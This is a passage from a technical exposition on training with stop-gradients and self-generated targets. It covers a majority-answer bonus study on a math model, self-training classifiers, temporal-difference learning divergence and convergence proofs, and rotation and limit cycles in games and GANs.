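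Hwang and Hwang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, half of which they chose because the model's most common answer was wrong. They used groups of eight samples and a bonus for rare answers, which by their theory needed a strength of 0.514 to prevent certainty. After 200 steps without the bonus, one answer made up at least 95% of the samples on 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked. With a bonus of 0.6, this happened on at most 1.9% of those problems in all six runs. The same bonus had little effect when they added it after GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and one answer still dominated to this degree on 62% to 77% of the problems.

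With the bonus, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without it. But single-sample accuracy was only 36.5%, compared with 48.1% without the bonus and 35.4% before training. The added variety is useful when a later check can pick out correct answers, but training without the bonus is better when someone will see only one answer. Hwang and Hwang also prove that, with separate logits, a term that treats all answers alike cannot change their order under the average update, so it cannot correct a wrong majority.

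### Training on predicted labels

A classifier can also learn from the probabilities it predicts. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* studies this method for adapting image classifiers to new kinds of images. A teacher predicts class probabilities for an unlabelled image, and a student trains to match them. Each divides its class scores f by a temperature, τ_t for the teacher and τ_s for the student, and then applies the softmax. A lower temperature gives more confident probabilities.

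If the teacher is the student's current copy behind a stop-gradient, the usual cross-entropy loss moves the scores at the rate

f′ = [softmax(f/τ_t) − softmax(f/τ_s)]/τ_s.

When the temperatures are equal, the nominal loss is the entropy of the prediction, which is lowest when the classifier is certain. But the update is zero at every parameter setting, so training does not reduce this loss.

With unequal temperatures, the update has a potential for any number of classes:

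Φ(f) = [τ_s log Σ exp(f_j/τ_s) − τ_t log Σ exp(f_j/τ_t)]/τ_s.

Differentiating each term of Φ gives one of the two softmax functions. For a whole network, the potential is the sum of Φ over the images. If the teacher is sharper than the student, Φ is positive and falls to zero as one class becomes certain. In the limit where the teacher always picks its top class, Φ is −log of the student's largest probability, which has the same optima as the majority reward. If the teacher is softer than the student, Φ is lowest when all classes are equally likely.

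*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* analyses two classes and two images whose updates affect each other. In its model, collapse means that the score is zero for every image, so the classifier is always undecided. For one image with score z, the update near zero is approximately

z′ = (z/4τ_s)(1/τ_t − 1/τ_s).

The undecided point therefore repels exactly when τ_s > τ_t. With τ_s = 1, a small score grows at rate 0.25 if τ_t = 0.5 and shrinks at rate 0.125 if τ_t = 2. The paper proves that this condition prevents collapse in the two-image model, and the same threshold applies to a teacher that lags behind the student.

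Without the stop-gradient, the moving target adds another push away from zero, and the condition becomes τ_s > τ_t/2. So here the stop-gradient makes collapse easier, the opposite of its effect in image encoders. At equal temperatures, ordinary gradient descent on the entropy leaves the undecided point, while adding the stop-gradient keeps the model where it starts.

In the paper's experiments, the temperatures at which a real network was stable or unstable on corrupted images roughly matched those in the two-image model. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, labels from a fixed teacher reduced a normalized error score from 69.5 to 54.0. Updating the teacher after every pass through the data reduced it to 49.7, and updating after every step, to 49.2. These runs used the teacher's top class as the label, with a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels.

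Updating the labels therefore helped, but a loss that favours certainty also had drawbacks in the same experiments. The average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy rose from 2.3 to 10.6 percentage points. Training for too many passes eventually ruined the classifiers, with or without a stop-gradient, so the researchers had to choose when to stop.

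## Value estimates learned from later value estimates

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, predicts future rewards by training each prediction to match a slightly later one. A program moves through a sequence of states, such as positions in a game, and receives a reward r at each step. The value V(s) of a state s is the average total of the rewards that follow it, with a reward k steps later weighted by γᵏ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later has a weight of about a third. We assume the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, stays fixed, so the next state depends only on the current state and chance.

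The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′, so the true values satisfy the Bellman equation V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]. TD learning treats this equation as a regression problem. After each move from s to s′, it trains the estimate V_θ(s) to match r + γV_θ(s′), with the later estimate held fixed. The nominal loss is

½E[(r + γ sg(V_θ(s′)) − V_θ(s))²].

The squared quantity is the TD error, δ, and training moves θ along E[δ∇V_θ(s)]. As with the self-labelled models, the targets come from the model itself. But a prediction and its target are for different times, so swapping them means running the process backwards in time.

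### The average update

Suppose the estimate is linear, V_θ(s) = φ(s)ᵀθ, where φ(s) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the state. In this section, Φ is the matrix with one row of features for each state, and U is a potential. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities, R the list of average rewards from each state, and D the diagonal matrix with each state's share of the updates. The average update is then

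F(θ) = b − Aθ, with A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ and b = ΦᵀDR.

If A is invertible, the only fixed point is θ* = A⁻¹b. The Jacobian is −A, so a potential exists exactly when A is symmetric. The entry of A in row i and column j is

E[φᵢ(s)φⱼ(s)] − γE[φᵢ(s)φⱼ(s′)].

The first term doesn't change if we swap i and j. The second does, unless the average product of feature i now and feature j at the next step equals the average product of feature j now and feature i at the next step. Most processes don't have this symmetry. According to lecture slides for a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Off-policy methods with approximation*, Etienne Barnard (1993) used this argument to show that the TD update is not the gradient of any function.

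### A ring of three states

Take three states in a ring, where 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 3 and 3 leads back to 1. Leaving state 1 earns a reward of 1, the other moves earn nothing, and γ = 0.9. If each state has its own parameter and receives a third of the updates, the estimates change at the rates

V₁′ = (1 + 0.9V₂ − V₁)/3, V₂′ = (0.9V₃ − V₂)/3, V₃′ = (0.9V₁ − V₃)/3.

V₂ influences the update to V₁, but V₁ does not influence the update to V₂, so the updates are not the gradient of any loss function. The eigenvalues of A are 0.033 and 0.483 ± 0.260i. Their real parts are all positive, so training converges from every starting point to the true values, 3.69, 2.99 and 3.32.

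The complex eigenvalues make the differences between the three errors rotate as they shrink. This spiral would be hard to see on a plot, because the differences shrink by a factor of about 120,000 in one turn. The average error halves every 21 units of time without rotating. The nominal loss also falls along every path in this example, so training ends at the minimum of that loss, although it does not follow the loss's gradient.

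### Two states whose estimates grow without limit

The textbook chapter, also called *Off-policy Methods with Approximation* (2018), gives a very small example of divergence. Two states have the estimates w and 2w, where w is the only parameter. The first state always leads to the second, with no reward, and training updates only the first. The TD error is 2γw − w, so

w′ = (2γ − 1)w.

If γ is greater than ½, w grows from any start except zero, because each increase in the first estimate raises its target by even more. The nominal loss is ½(2γ − 1)²w², and its only minimum is w = 0, which is also the correct answer if there are no rewards. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, 100 steps take w from 10 to about 22,000. At γ = 1, this is the earlier example of training that moves uphill, ½(θ − 2 sg(θ))², with w in place of θ.

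The divergence depends on leaving out the second state. Suppose the process stays in the second state with probability 1 − ε at each step and otherwise ends, and that every run starts in the first state. If training updates each state as often as the process visits it, one run contains one update to the first state and an average of 1/ε updates to the second. The average change in w over a run is then proportional to

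−[1 + 2γ + 4(1 − γ)/ε]w,

which always points towards zero. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, training converges if more than 51% of the updates are at the second state. The process itself spends 91% of its steps there.

Training is on-policy if it updates states as often as the policy visits them, and off-policy otherwise. Off-policy training lets a program learn about one policy from data that another policy produced. Reweighting the data can correct for differences in how often the two policies choose each action, but not for how often training updates each state.

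Leemon Baird's example of off-policy divergence has seven states, eight parameters and no rewards. The policy always moves to the seventh state, but training updates all seven states equally often. The estimates are 2wᵢ + w₈ for the first six states and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh. Setting all the parameters to zero gives the true values. With γ = 0.99, however, the average update makes the parameters grow along a direction at rate 0.24, so they diverge even without sampling noise. According to Sutton and Barto's chapter, this happens at any learning rate, however small. Updating states as often as the policy visits them would restore convergence.

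### Holding the target fixed for longer

Many programs compute the targets with a separate copy of the network, called a target network. They either replace the copy's weights with the trained network's at intervals or move them slowly toward the trained network's, as BYOL does. Between replacements the targets stay fixed, so training is ordinary regression and minimizes a true loss function.

Computing the targets from a copy of w does not stop the divergence in the example with estimates w and 2w. If each regression finishes before the copy is refreshed, it multiplies w by 2γ, or 1.8 when γ = 0.9. If the copy instead follows w at rate α, w still grows for every positive α. At α = 0.01 its growth rate is 0.008, compared with 0.8 without the copy. Training on the second state as well may not help either. Sutton and Barto's chapter shows that when the two states have equal weight, each completed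 regression multiplies w by γ(6 − 4ε)/5, which is 1.109 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1.

Baird's example does converge if training completes each regression before the target network is refreshed. Its features can match any list of targets exactly, so each refresh replaces every estimate with 0.99 times the previous estimate for the seventh state. All the estimates shrink to zero, though halving them takes 69 refreshes. A target network does not change the fixed points, but it can change whether training converges to them.

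### What the full gradient finds instead

Removing the stop-gradient gives residual-gradient learning, which moves θ along

E[δ(∇V_θ(s) − γ∇V_θ(s′))].

This is gradient descent on the nominal loss. In the example with estimates w and 2w, it gives w′ = −(2γ − 1)²w, so w shrinks to zero unless γ = ½. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* (1998) lists kinds of decision problem where residual algorithms converge but the usual algorithms can fail to.

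But the minimum of the nominal loss can be the wrong answer. In the A-split example, which the slides attribute to Dayan (1992), state A leads to B or C with equal probability and no reward. B then ends the run with a reward of 1, and C ends it with a reward of 0. There is no discounting, so the true values are ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The average sum of squared TD errors over a run is

½[(V_B − V_A)² + (1 − V_B)²] + ½[(V_C − V_A)² + V_C²].

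The nominal loss is lowest at V_A = ½, V_B = ¾ and V_C = ¼, where it equals 1/8, compared with 1/4 at the true values. TD learning finds the true values because it trains B and C only on the rewards that follow them and trains A towards the average of B and C. If all three estimates start at ½, the nominal loss falls from 1/4 to 1/8 as training passes through the minimum, then rises back to 1/4 as the estimates become correct.

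The reason is that the average of δ² at each state equals the square of the average of δ plus the variance of δ. The Bellman equation requires only that the average of δ be zero. The variance at A comes from the chance move to B or C, and the full gradient reduces it by moving the estimates of B and C closer together.

In *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning* (1995), Bertsekas proposes minimizing the squared averages instead. His method draws two independent next states from each state, computes δ from one and takes the gradient at the other. This finds the true values in the A-split example, but it needs a simulator that can repeat a move from the same state, unless the moves are deterministic.

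Even with such a simulator, the squared average of δ can be a poor objective if the features do not distinguish all the states. The slides describe two processes that produce identical data. In both, a visit to A with no reward is followed by a run of visits to B. Each visit to B gives a reward of −1, except the last, which gives 1. In one process, B is a single state, and the run ends at random. In the other, B is two states with the same features, each with a fixed reward. If all the value estimates are zero, the objective's mean over states is 0 in the first process and 2/3 in the second. The estimates that minimize the objective also differ between the processes, so no algorithm can find them from the data alone.

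The full gradient can also be slow. Both methods reach the true values in the three-state ring because nothing there is random, but the full gradient reduces the average error at rate 0.0033, one tenth of TD's rate. The full gradient multiplies the error by I − γP twice, so when this matrix shrinks an error to a tenth of its size, the correction is only a hundredth of the error's size.

Another group of algorithms, gradient TD methods, minimizes a different loss, (b − Aθ)ᵀ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹(b − Aθ). This loss is zero exactly at TD's fixed points. If A is invertible, θ* is therefore its only minimum, and the updates move θ toward it even where TD diverges. *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023) reports that these algorithms converge on Baird's example, but very slowly.

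### Why on-policy training converges

On-policy TD with linear estimates has a Lyapunov function, the squared distance to the fixed point. Let e = θ − θ*, and let f(s) = φ(s)ᵀe be the difference between the current estimate and the estimate at the fixed point. Then

d/dt ½‖e‖² = −eᵀAe = −(E[f(s)²] − γE[f(s)f(s′)]).

In on-policy training, s and s′ have the same distribution in the long run, so f(s)² and f(s′)² have the same average. The average of a product is at most half the sum of the average squares, so E[f(s)f(s′)] is at most E[f(s)²]. The distance therefore falls at least as fast as

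d/dt ½‖e‖² ≤ −(1 − γ)E[f(s)²].

If the features are linearly independent and the policy keeps visiting every state, the right side is negative everywhere except at θ*. The argument fails when the two estimates are w and 2w, because the average of f(s′)² is then four times the average of f(s)².

In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that training on a single endless run of the process converges with probability one, despite sampling noise. They also bounded the error at the fixed point. By one such bound, the root mean squared error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error that any θ can achieve, a factor of 2.3 for γ = 0.9 and 7.1 for γ = 0.99.

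The bound becomes too loose to be useful as γ approaches 1, and Bertsekas gives an example of how badly TD can do without discounting. His process moves down one state at a time from 50 to 0, and the estimated total cost from state i is iw, where w is the learned weight. The first move costs −49 and every other move costs 1, so the true total from state i is i, except at state 50, where it is 0. The best least-squares fit is w = 0.94, but TD converges to w = −0.96. It therefore predicts a total cost of −47 from state 49, where the true cost is 49. Following the full gradient leads to w = 0, which is better than TD's answer but still poor.

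### Gradient splitting and reversible processes

We can rewrite the rate at which the distance falls as

N(θ) = (1 − γ)E[f(s)²] + (γ/2)E[(f(s′) − f(s))²].

The first term measures how large the errors are relative to the fixed point. The second measures how much they change from one state to the next, and is γ times the squared Dirichlet norm of f. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) shows that the negative of the on-policy TD update splits the gradient of N. A linear map B(θ − a) splits the gradient of the quadratic (θ − a)ᵀS(θ − a) if S is the symmetric part of B, that is, if B + Bᵀ = 2S.

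The antisymmetric part of A adds a sideways movement to the TD update but doesn't change eᵀAe. From any given setting, training therefore approaches θ* at the same initial rate as gradient descent on ½N. The two updates have the same component toward θ*, but the sideways movement can make the TD update longer, and then it makes a larger angle with the direction to θ*. Liu and Olshevsky say the two angles are the same, which isn't quite right. In the three-state ring, when only the first estimate is wrong, the TD update is 42° away from the direction to θ* and the gradient step is 32° away.

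Liu and Olshevsky use the splitting to apply standard convergence proofs for gradient descent to TD almost unchanged. At γ = 1, however, N contains only the second term. That term is zero whenever all the errors are equal, so nothing corrects an error that is the same in every state. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case, where values are estimated relative to a long-run average reward. Tian and colleagues add a condition that fixes the average estimate. Enforcing it requires a product of two averages, so their main algorithm samples from two independent runs. They then use gradient splitting to prove convergence to a single solution.

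The sideways movement disappears if the process is reversible, meaning that in the long run it moves from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s. A and its transpose are then equal. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proves that on-policy TD then has a potential for any smooth family of estimates, including neural networks. The average update is the negative gradient of

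U(θ) = ½(1 − γ)E[h(s)²] + ¼γE[(h(s′) − h(s))²],

where h = V_θ − V is the error relative to the true values. The gradient of U contains the influence of each state on the next and of the next state on the one before. TD computes only the first of these, but in a reversible process the two are equal on average. Training therefore descends a measure of the true error, which nobody could compute without already knowing the true values. At γ = 1, with the average reward subtracted, the potential is half the squared Dirichlet norm of the error.

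The three-state ring becomes reversible if the process moves in either direction with equal probability. The eigenvalues of A are then 0.033, 0.483 and 0.483, which are the real parts of the eigenvalues for the one-way ring.

Ollivier acknowledges that reversibility is restrictive. It requires every move to have some chance of being undone, as when a program wanders around a map with two-way roads. If a process isn't reversible, following the gradient of the same error would require sampling the states that lead into the current one, along with the rewards for those transitions.

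### Nonlinear estimates can diverge on-policy

If the estimates are not linear in θ, on-policy training can also diverge. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave an example with three states and one parameter. At each step the process either stays where it is or moves to the next state of a ring, each with probability ½. There are no rewards, so all the true values are zero. With the parameter rescaled, the estimates are

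V_s(θ) = e^(cθ) cos(θ + 2πs/3), s = 1, 2, 3,

where c is a small positive number. As θ increases, the list of three estimates traces a spiral that winds outwards from zero. Averaging the TD update over the three states gives

θ′ = ½e^(2cθ)[√3γ/4 − c(1 − γ/4)].

For γ = 0.9, this is positive whenever c is below 0.503, and training then moves outwards along the spiral. With c = 0.1, the update is 0.156e^(0.2θ), and in continuous time θ goes from zero to infinity in 32 time units.

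This happens because training can only move the estimates along the curve. If the three estimates could change freely, each would move towards its target and all would shrink to zero. The targets are smaller than the estimates and rotated relative to them. Because the curve is nearly circular, moving along it mostly rotates the estimates, and rotating them towards the targets takes them further from zero.

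With one parameter there is always a potential, which here is U(θ) = −0.78e^(0.2θ). It decreases without bound as θ increases, so having a potential does not guarantee convergence. The nominal loss is 0.34e^(0.2θ). Because the potential is a negative multiple of this loss, TD performs gradient ascent on the loss it is supposed to reduce.

The slides use the term "deadly triad" for the combination of learning from later estimates, approximating values with few parameters and training off-policy, and state that any two of these are safe together. This is true for linear estimates with suitable features, but the spiral's nonlinear estimates diverge even without off-policy training. If we make the process reversible, with a probability of ¼ of moving in each direction, the update for c = 0.1 becomes −0.039e^(0.2θ) and the same estimates shrink to the true values, as Ollivier's theorem implies.

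### Convergence with noise and weight decay

Strong enough weight decay can stop the moving target from causing divergence. In the example with estimates w and 2w, weight decay of strength λ changes the update to

w′ = 2γw − (1 + λ)w.

If the target were frozen, w would converge at rate 1 + λ. But the target moves 2γ times as fast as w, so training converges only if 1 + λ is greater than 2γ.

Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, prove a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. They consider the mean-field limit, where the layer has infinitely many units and training changes a probability distribution q over a single unit's parameters. They add weight decay and random noise of strength τ to the TD update. The proof has three steps.

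1. Compute the targets from a distribution μ and hold them fixed. Let F(μ, q) be the squared error of q on those targets, plus the weight-decay penalty, minus τ times the entropy of q. For each μ, one distribution T(μ) minimizes F.
2. Let ρτ be the rate at which training would approach T(μ) if the targets stayed fixed, and let L be a bound on how strongly the targets respond to changes in the network. If ρτ > L, the gap G = F(q, q) − F(q, T(q)) falls at least as fast as e^(−2(ρτ − L)t).
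3. Under the same condition, T brings any two distributions closer together by at least the factor L/ρτ. There is therefore exactly one distribution with T(q) = q, and training converges to it from every start with finite F.

Under this condition, G is a strict Lyapunov function, so training cannot cycle even though the field generally has no potential. According to the paper, earlier convergence proofs for neural TD applied to networks that stayed close to their initial weights, while the earlier mean-field proof allowed the network to learn new features but did not show that training settles. The argument also covers a form of off-policy Q-learning that estimates the value of each action and rewards varied choices.

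The proof assumes bounded activation functions with bounded derivatives and requires ρ to hold for every pair of distributions that supply the targets and the predictions. It applies to exact averages in continuous time, and Settai and colleagues give no guarantee for finite networks, discrete steps or sampled data.

Meeting the condition ρτ > L can also degrade the network's estimates. The paper gives one way to guarantee the condition, by making λ larger than L plus a bound on the curvature that the data can add to a unit's loss. This makes each unit's loss convex, so all the units are drawn to the same parameter setting and only the noise keeps them apart. If both of the paper's activation functions are tanh, that setting is zero, so the network's estimates go to zero as the noise shrinks, whatever the rewards are. With a better estimate of ρ, the theorem could still apply under weaker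 weight decay.

Settai and colleagues bound the error that regularization adds. When a network that can represent the true values is trained on-policy, its mean squared error is at most τK/(1 − γ). Here K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from a normal distribution with variance τ/λ to one that represents the true values.

They also trained finite networks to evaluate fixed policies in small versions of two Atari games. In Asterix, without regularization, the nominal loss fell and then rose over a long period, and weight decay prevented most of the rise. In Breakout, training was already stable and regularization made less difference. Adding noise to weight decay had only a modest effect in these runs. The experiments did not measure ρ or L, so they do not show whether the theorem's condition held.

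## Updates that go round in circles

In the one-way ring of three states, the errors rotated as they shrank, and training still converged. The following loss produces rotation without any shrinking:

x·sg(y) − sg(x)·y.

Its value is xy − xy = 0 at every setting of the two parameters. But its derivative in x is y and its derivative in y is −x, so training follows

x′ = −y, y′ = x.

The derivative of x² + y² is then −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the parameters circle the origin forever. The loss stays at zero throughout.

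### What finite steps do to a circle

Real training takes steps of finite size, and each step leaves the circle along a straight line. With learning rate η, a step multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + η²). For η = 0.1 this factor is about 1.005, and a full turn takes 63 steps. After 1,000 steps the parameters have circled the origin almost 16 times and are 145 times as far from it as when they started.

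A smaller learning rate slows the growth but doesn't remove it. With η = 0.01, covering the same amount of training time takes 10,000 steps and multiplies the distance by 1.65. If the learning rate is 1/k at step k, the distance never exceeds 1.92 times its starting value, but the parameters still don't converge. They keep circling ever more slowly and complete only about two turns in the first million steps, so the run could easily look as if it had converged.

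The order of the updates matters too. If we update x first and then use the new x to update y, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays exactly constant as long as η is below 2. For η = 0.1, the path is a slightly flattened circle whose radius varies by about 5%. With this order, the average of all the parameter settings visited so far tends to the origin. With simultaneous updates, averaging doesn't help, because after 1,000 steps the average is 1.45 times as far from the origin as the starting point.

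### A limit cycle around the only minimum

The circles above are fragile, since any inward or outward push destroys them. A limit cycle is more robust because nearby paths return to it. To build one, let Q be an anticlockwise quarter-turn, so that Qθ = (−θ₂, θ₁), and use the squared distance to a target, ½‖θ − sg(T(θ))‖², with

T(θ) = θ + Qθ + θ(1 − ‖θ‖²).

The update is T(θ) − θ. Its first part, Qθ, turns θ around the origin, and its second part moves θ towards or away from the origin. If r is the distance from the origin, then

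r′ = r(1 − r²),

and the angle increases at rate 1. The origin is the only fixed point and it repels. Every other start leads to the circle r = 1, which training then follows forever. The limit cycle that Shen and colleagues drew comes from a field of this kind.

The two parts of the update are perpendicular, with lengths r and r|1 − r²|, so the nominal loss is

L = ½r²[1 + (1 − r²)²] = r² − r⁴ + ½r⁶.

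The derivative of the loss with respect to r² is 1 − 2r² + (3/2)r⁴, which is positive everywhere, so the loss rises in every direction from the origin and has no other minimum. Training that starts at r = 0.01 has an initial loss of 0.0001. It reaches r = 0.99 in about one turn, and the loss levels off at ½.

True gradient descent on the same loss follows

r′ = −r(2 − 4r² + 3r⁴).

The bracket is never less than 2/3, so every path runs straight to the origin once the stop-gradient is removed. This is the same minimum that repels every path when the stop-gradient is in place.

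Finite steps disrupt this example much less than the first. With η = 0.1, the cycle's radius is 1.025 instead of 1, and nearby paths still return to it. The function (1 − r²)² never increases during training, so it is a Lyapunov function, but not a strict one, because it stays at zero everywhere on the circle.

### Stop-gradients as games

Game theory already has terms for updates like these. In a differentiable game, each player controls some of the parameters and has its own loss. It moves its parameters down the gradient of that loss while treating the other players' parameters as fixed. To write a two-player game as a single loss, we add the players' losses and, in each one, put a stop-gradient on the other player's parameters so that they are treated as fixed. For example, the loss x·sg(y) − sg(x)·y represents the game in which one player adjusts x to minimize xy and the other adjusts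 y to minimize −xy. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) use this game as their smallest example of a cycle in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*.

We can also write a stop-gradient loss as a game, using the two-copy form O(θ, ξ). One player moves θ to reduce O, and the other moves ξ to reduce ½‖ξ − θ‖², so ξ follows θ. BYOL's averaged copy follows slowly, while SimSiam's copy follows instantly. Goldstein and colleagues describe their own stop-gradient method as formally a two-player game. In their two-parameter example, the player who controls θ₂ never moves.

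A natural notion of success in a game is a local Nash equilibrium, where no player can lower its loss with a small change to its own parameters. But such an equilibrium need not be an attractor. In the limit-cycle example, the origin is a Nash equilibrium of the game between θ and its copy ξ, since each player's loss is at its minimum given the other's position. Yet the origin repels nearby parameters, and it still does if the copy lags behind at any positive rate.

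An attractor is also not always an equilibrium of the game. The origin is an attractor under the earlier field (θ₁ − 2θ₂, 2θ₁ − 2θ₂). If we treat this field as a game, the first player's loss is −½θ₁² + 2θ₁θ₂, which has a maximum at θ₁ = 0 when θ₂ = 0. Training ends at this point, the first player's worst nearby position, because the second player's responses push the first player back to it.

### Splitting the Jacobian

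Letcher and colleagues split the Jacobian at each point into its symmetric part H and its antisymmetric part K to see how much of an update is rotation. The random-direction test compares the same two matrices. A game is a potential game if K is zero everywhere, and they call it Hamiltonian, after the equations of classical mechanics, if H is zero everywhere.

Along a training path the update F changes at the rate JF. Because vᵀKv = 0 for every vector v, the length of the update satisfies

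d/dt ½‖F‖² = FᵀJF = FᵀHF.

In a Hamiltonian game the right side is zero, so the update never gets shorter. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) describes this in terms of a conserved quantity whose gradient is always perpendicular to the direction of training. For x·sg(y) − sg(x)·y, that quantity is ½(x² + y²), which is constant on each circle around the origin.

For a loss of the form ½‖θ − sg(T(θ))‖², the nominal loss is ½‖F‖². By the same equation, training reduces it wherever H is negative definite, however strong the rotation. In the three-state ring, H is negative definite and the nominal loss is a constant multiple of ‖F‖², so the loss fell along every path.

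H also limits what can happen near a fixed point, because the real part of each eigenvalue of J lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H. If H is negative definite, the point attracts, and if H is positive definite, it repels. If H has eigenvalues of both signs, the outcome depends on K. For example, the field (θ₁ − 2θ₂, 2θ₁ − 2θ₂) has a diagonal H with entries 1 and −2, so the origin would be a saddle without K. With K it attracts, because the rotation carries errors out of the growing direction and into the shrinking one before they get large. If K were half as large, the origin would still be a saddle.

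So rotation can help training converge, but it also restricts the learning rate. Suppose that J has eigenvalues −a ± bi, with a positive. Discrete steps converge only if

η < 2a/(a² + b²).

With a = 0.1 and no rotation, training converges at any learning rate below 20. With b = 1 the limit is 0.198, about a hundred times smaller. Letcher and colleagues list this among the main practical problems with gradient methods in games. Here ‖K‖²/‖H‖² is 100, yet training converges if the steps are small enough. A large ratio is therefore a reason to worry about the step size, but it isn't evidence of a cycle.

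*On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that an update cannot, in general, be split into a descent and a pure rotation. A pure rotation has a Jacobian that is antisymmetric everywhere, and such a Jacobian must be constant, so the rotation is the same at every point. The limit-cycle field does split this way, into the gradient of ½r² − ¼r⁴ and the rotation Qθ. In the two-weight network, no such split exists because the entries of K are ±½aτ, which vary with the encoder weight a.

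Letcher and colleagues use K to correct the update instead. Their method, symplectic gradient adjustment, adds λKF to F, where λ is a number that the user chooses. For the loss x·sg(y) − sg(x)·y, the update becomes

x′ = −y − λx, y′ = x − λy,

which spirals into the origin. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by 0.906. The method doesn't need the whole matrix K, only two products of the Jacobian with a vector, which cost about as much as two more backward passes.

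The sign of λ matters because the wrong sign can attract training to a fixed point that should repel it. In the limit-cycle example, the adjustment changes the growth rate of r from 1 − r² to 1 − r² − λ. At λ = ½ the cycle shrinks to radius 0.71, and when λ ≥ 1 the origin attracts every path. This is an improvement only if the origin is the solution we want. Letcher and colleagues give a rule for choosing the sign so that stable points attract and unstable ones repel.

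### The smallest adversarial network

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the best-known case of training by a game. A generator produces artificial samples, such as images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to fool the discriminator. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduce this to two parameters. Every real data point is the number 0, and the generator always produces the number x. The discriminator gives an input z the score yz, where a high score means "artificial". The generator minimizes, and the discriminator maximizes,

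f(xy) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The updates are

x′ = −f′(xy)y, y′ = f′(xy)x.

Written as a stop-gradient loss, this is f(x·sg(y)) − f(sg(x)·y), which is again zero everywhere. The updates are those of the opening example multiplied by the positive number f′(xy), so they follow the same circles at a different speed. The correct solution, x = y = 0, is at the centre of the circles.

Mescheder and colleagues attribute the cycle to overshooting. When x is positive, the discriminator's slope y rises and pushes x down towards the real data at zero. The slope is steepest when x reaches zero, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the generator overshoots again from the other side.

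With simultaneous steps, the distance from the solution grows at every learning rate, from any starting point except the solution itself. Near the solution, where f′ is about ½, it grows by a factor of √(1 + η²/4) per step, or 1.00125 at η = 0.1. In simulations by Mescheder and colleagues, alternating steps produced stable cycles. Training the discriminator faster didn't help either. If its rate is c times the generator's, cx² + y² stays constant and the circles become ellipses. In the two-weight network, by contrast, how fast the predictor learned could determine whether training collapsed.

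A penalty on the discriminator stops the rotation. It is proportional to the squared slope of the discriminator's score at the real data. In this example the slope is y, so a penalty of ½γy² changes the second update to

y′ = f′(xy)x − γy.

The squared distance x² + y² now changes at the rate −2γy². This rate is zero whenever y = 0, but training can't stay at y = 0 unless x is also zero, because otherwise y′ is not zero. In continuous time, every path therefore converges to the correct solution. The penalty acts directly only on y, but the rotation turns errors in x into errors in y, which the penalty then reduces.

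Near the solution, errors shrink at a rate that depends on the penalty strength γ. The rate is 0.05 for γ = 0.1, 0.5 for γ = 1, and 0.025 for γ = 10. It is low at γ = 10 because a heavily penalized discriminator gives the generator almost no signal. Finite steps of size η push the parameters outwards, and γ must exceed η/4 to overcome this.

Mescheder and colleagues prove that penalties of this kind make larger GANs converge when training starts close enough to the solution. Adding noise to the inputs also works. WGAN-GP, a popular alternative, does not always converge if the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step. It pulls the discriminator's slope towards a positive value, while the solution here requires a slope of zero.

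The original GAN paper also proposed a "non-saturating" loss, which gives the generator a stronger signal when the discriminator is outperforming it. In this example, it changes the first update to x′ = −f′(−xy)y, and Mescheder and colleagues report that continuous training then converges extremely slowly. A short calculation gives r′ ≈ −r³/16 for the radius near the solution, averaged over a turn. After a long time t, the radius is therefore about √(8/t), and reaching r = 0.01 takes about 80,000 units of time. Finite steps push outwards at the rate ηr/8, which is stronger than this inward pull when r is small. The two balance near r = √(2η), or 0.45 for η = 0.1, so training with finite steps settles on a limit cycle that continuous training doesn't have.

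*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) repeats this analysis for a newer loss that compares each artificial sample with a real one. In the two-parameter setting, the updates are identical to those in the earlier analysis, so training again goes in circles without a penalty and converges locally with one.

### Why no algorithm can always converge

Corrections such as these work near a suitable solution. One could hope for an algorithm that converges from every start in every game, but a game may have nowhere acceptable to stop. The limit-cycle field also describes a game in which the players control x and y and have the losses

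xy − ½x²(1 − y²) + ¼x⁴ and −xy − ½y²(1 − x²) + ¼y⁴.

Each player's loss grows without limit as that player's own parameter becomes large, so neither player gains by making its parameter ever larger. The only fixed point is the origin, where each player's loss has a local maximum in its own parameter. An algorithm that never converges to such a point can never converge in this game. This problem doesn't arise with a single smooth loss that grows in every direction, because such a loss must have a minimum.

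These updates are the same as those from ½‖θ − sg(T(θ))‖², whose only minimum is the origin. The way we write the loss determines whether the origin counts as the best point or the worst, but training goes to the unit circle either way.

Adding a stable fixed point does not necessarily stop training from going round in circles. Suppose we change the field only within a distance of 0.01 of the origin, so that the origin now attracts, and keep the rotation so that no new fixed points appear. The game then has one stable fixed point, but training that starts outside this small disc never enters it and still goes to the unit circle. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020) uses a similar construction, including games whose only critical point is a strict minimum but which are identical to another game outside a small ball.

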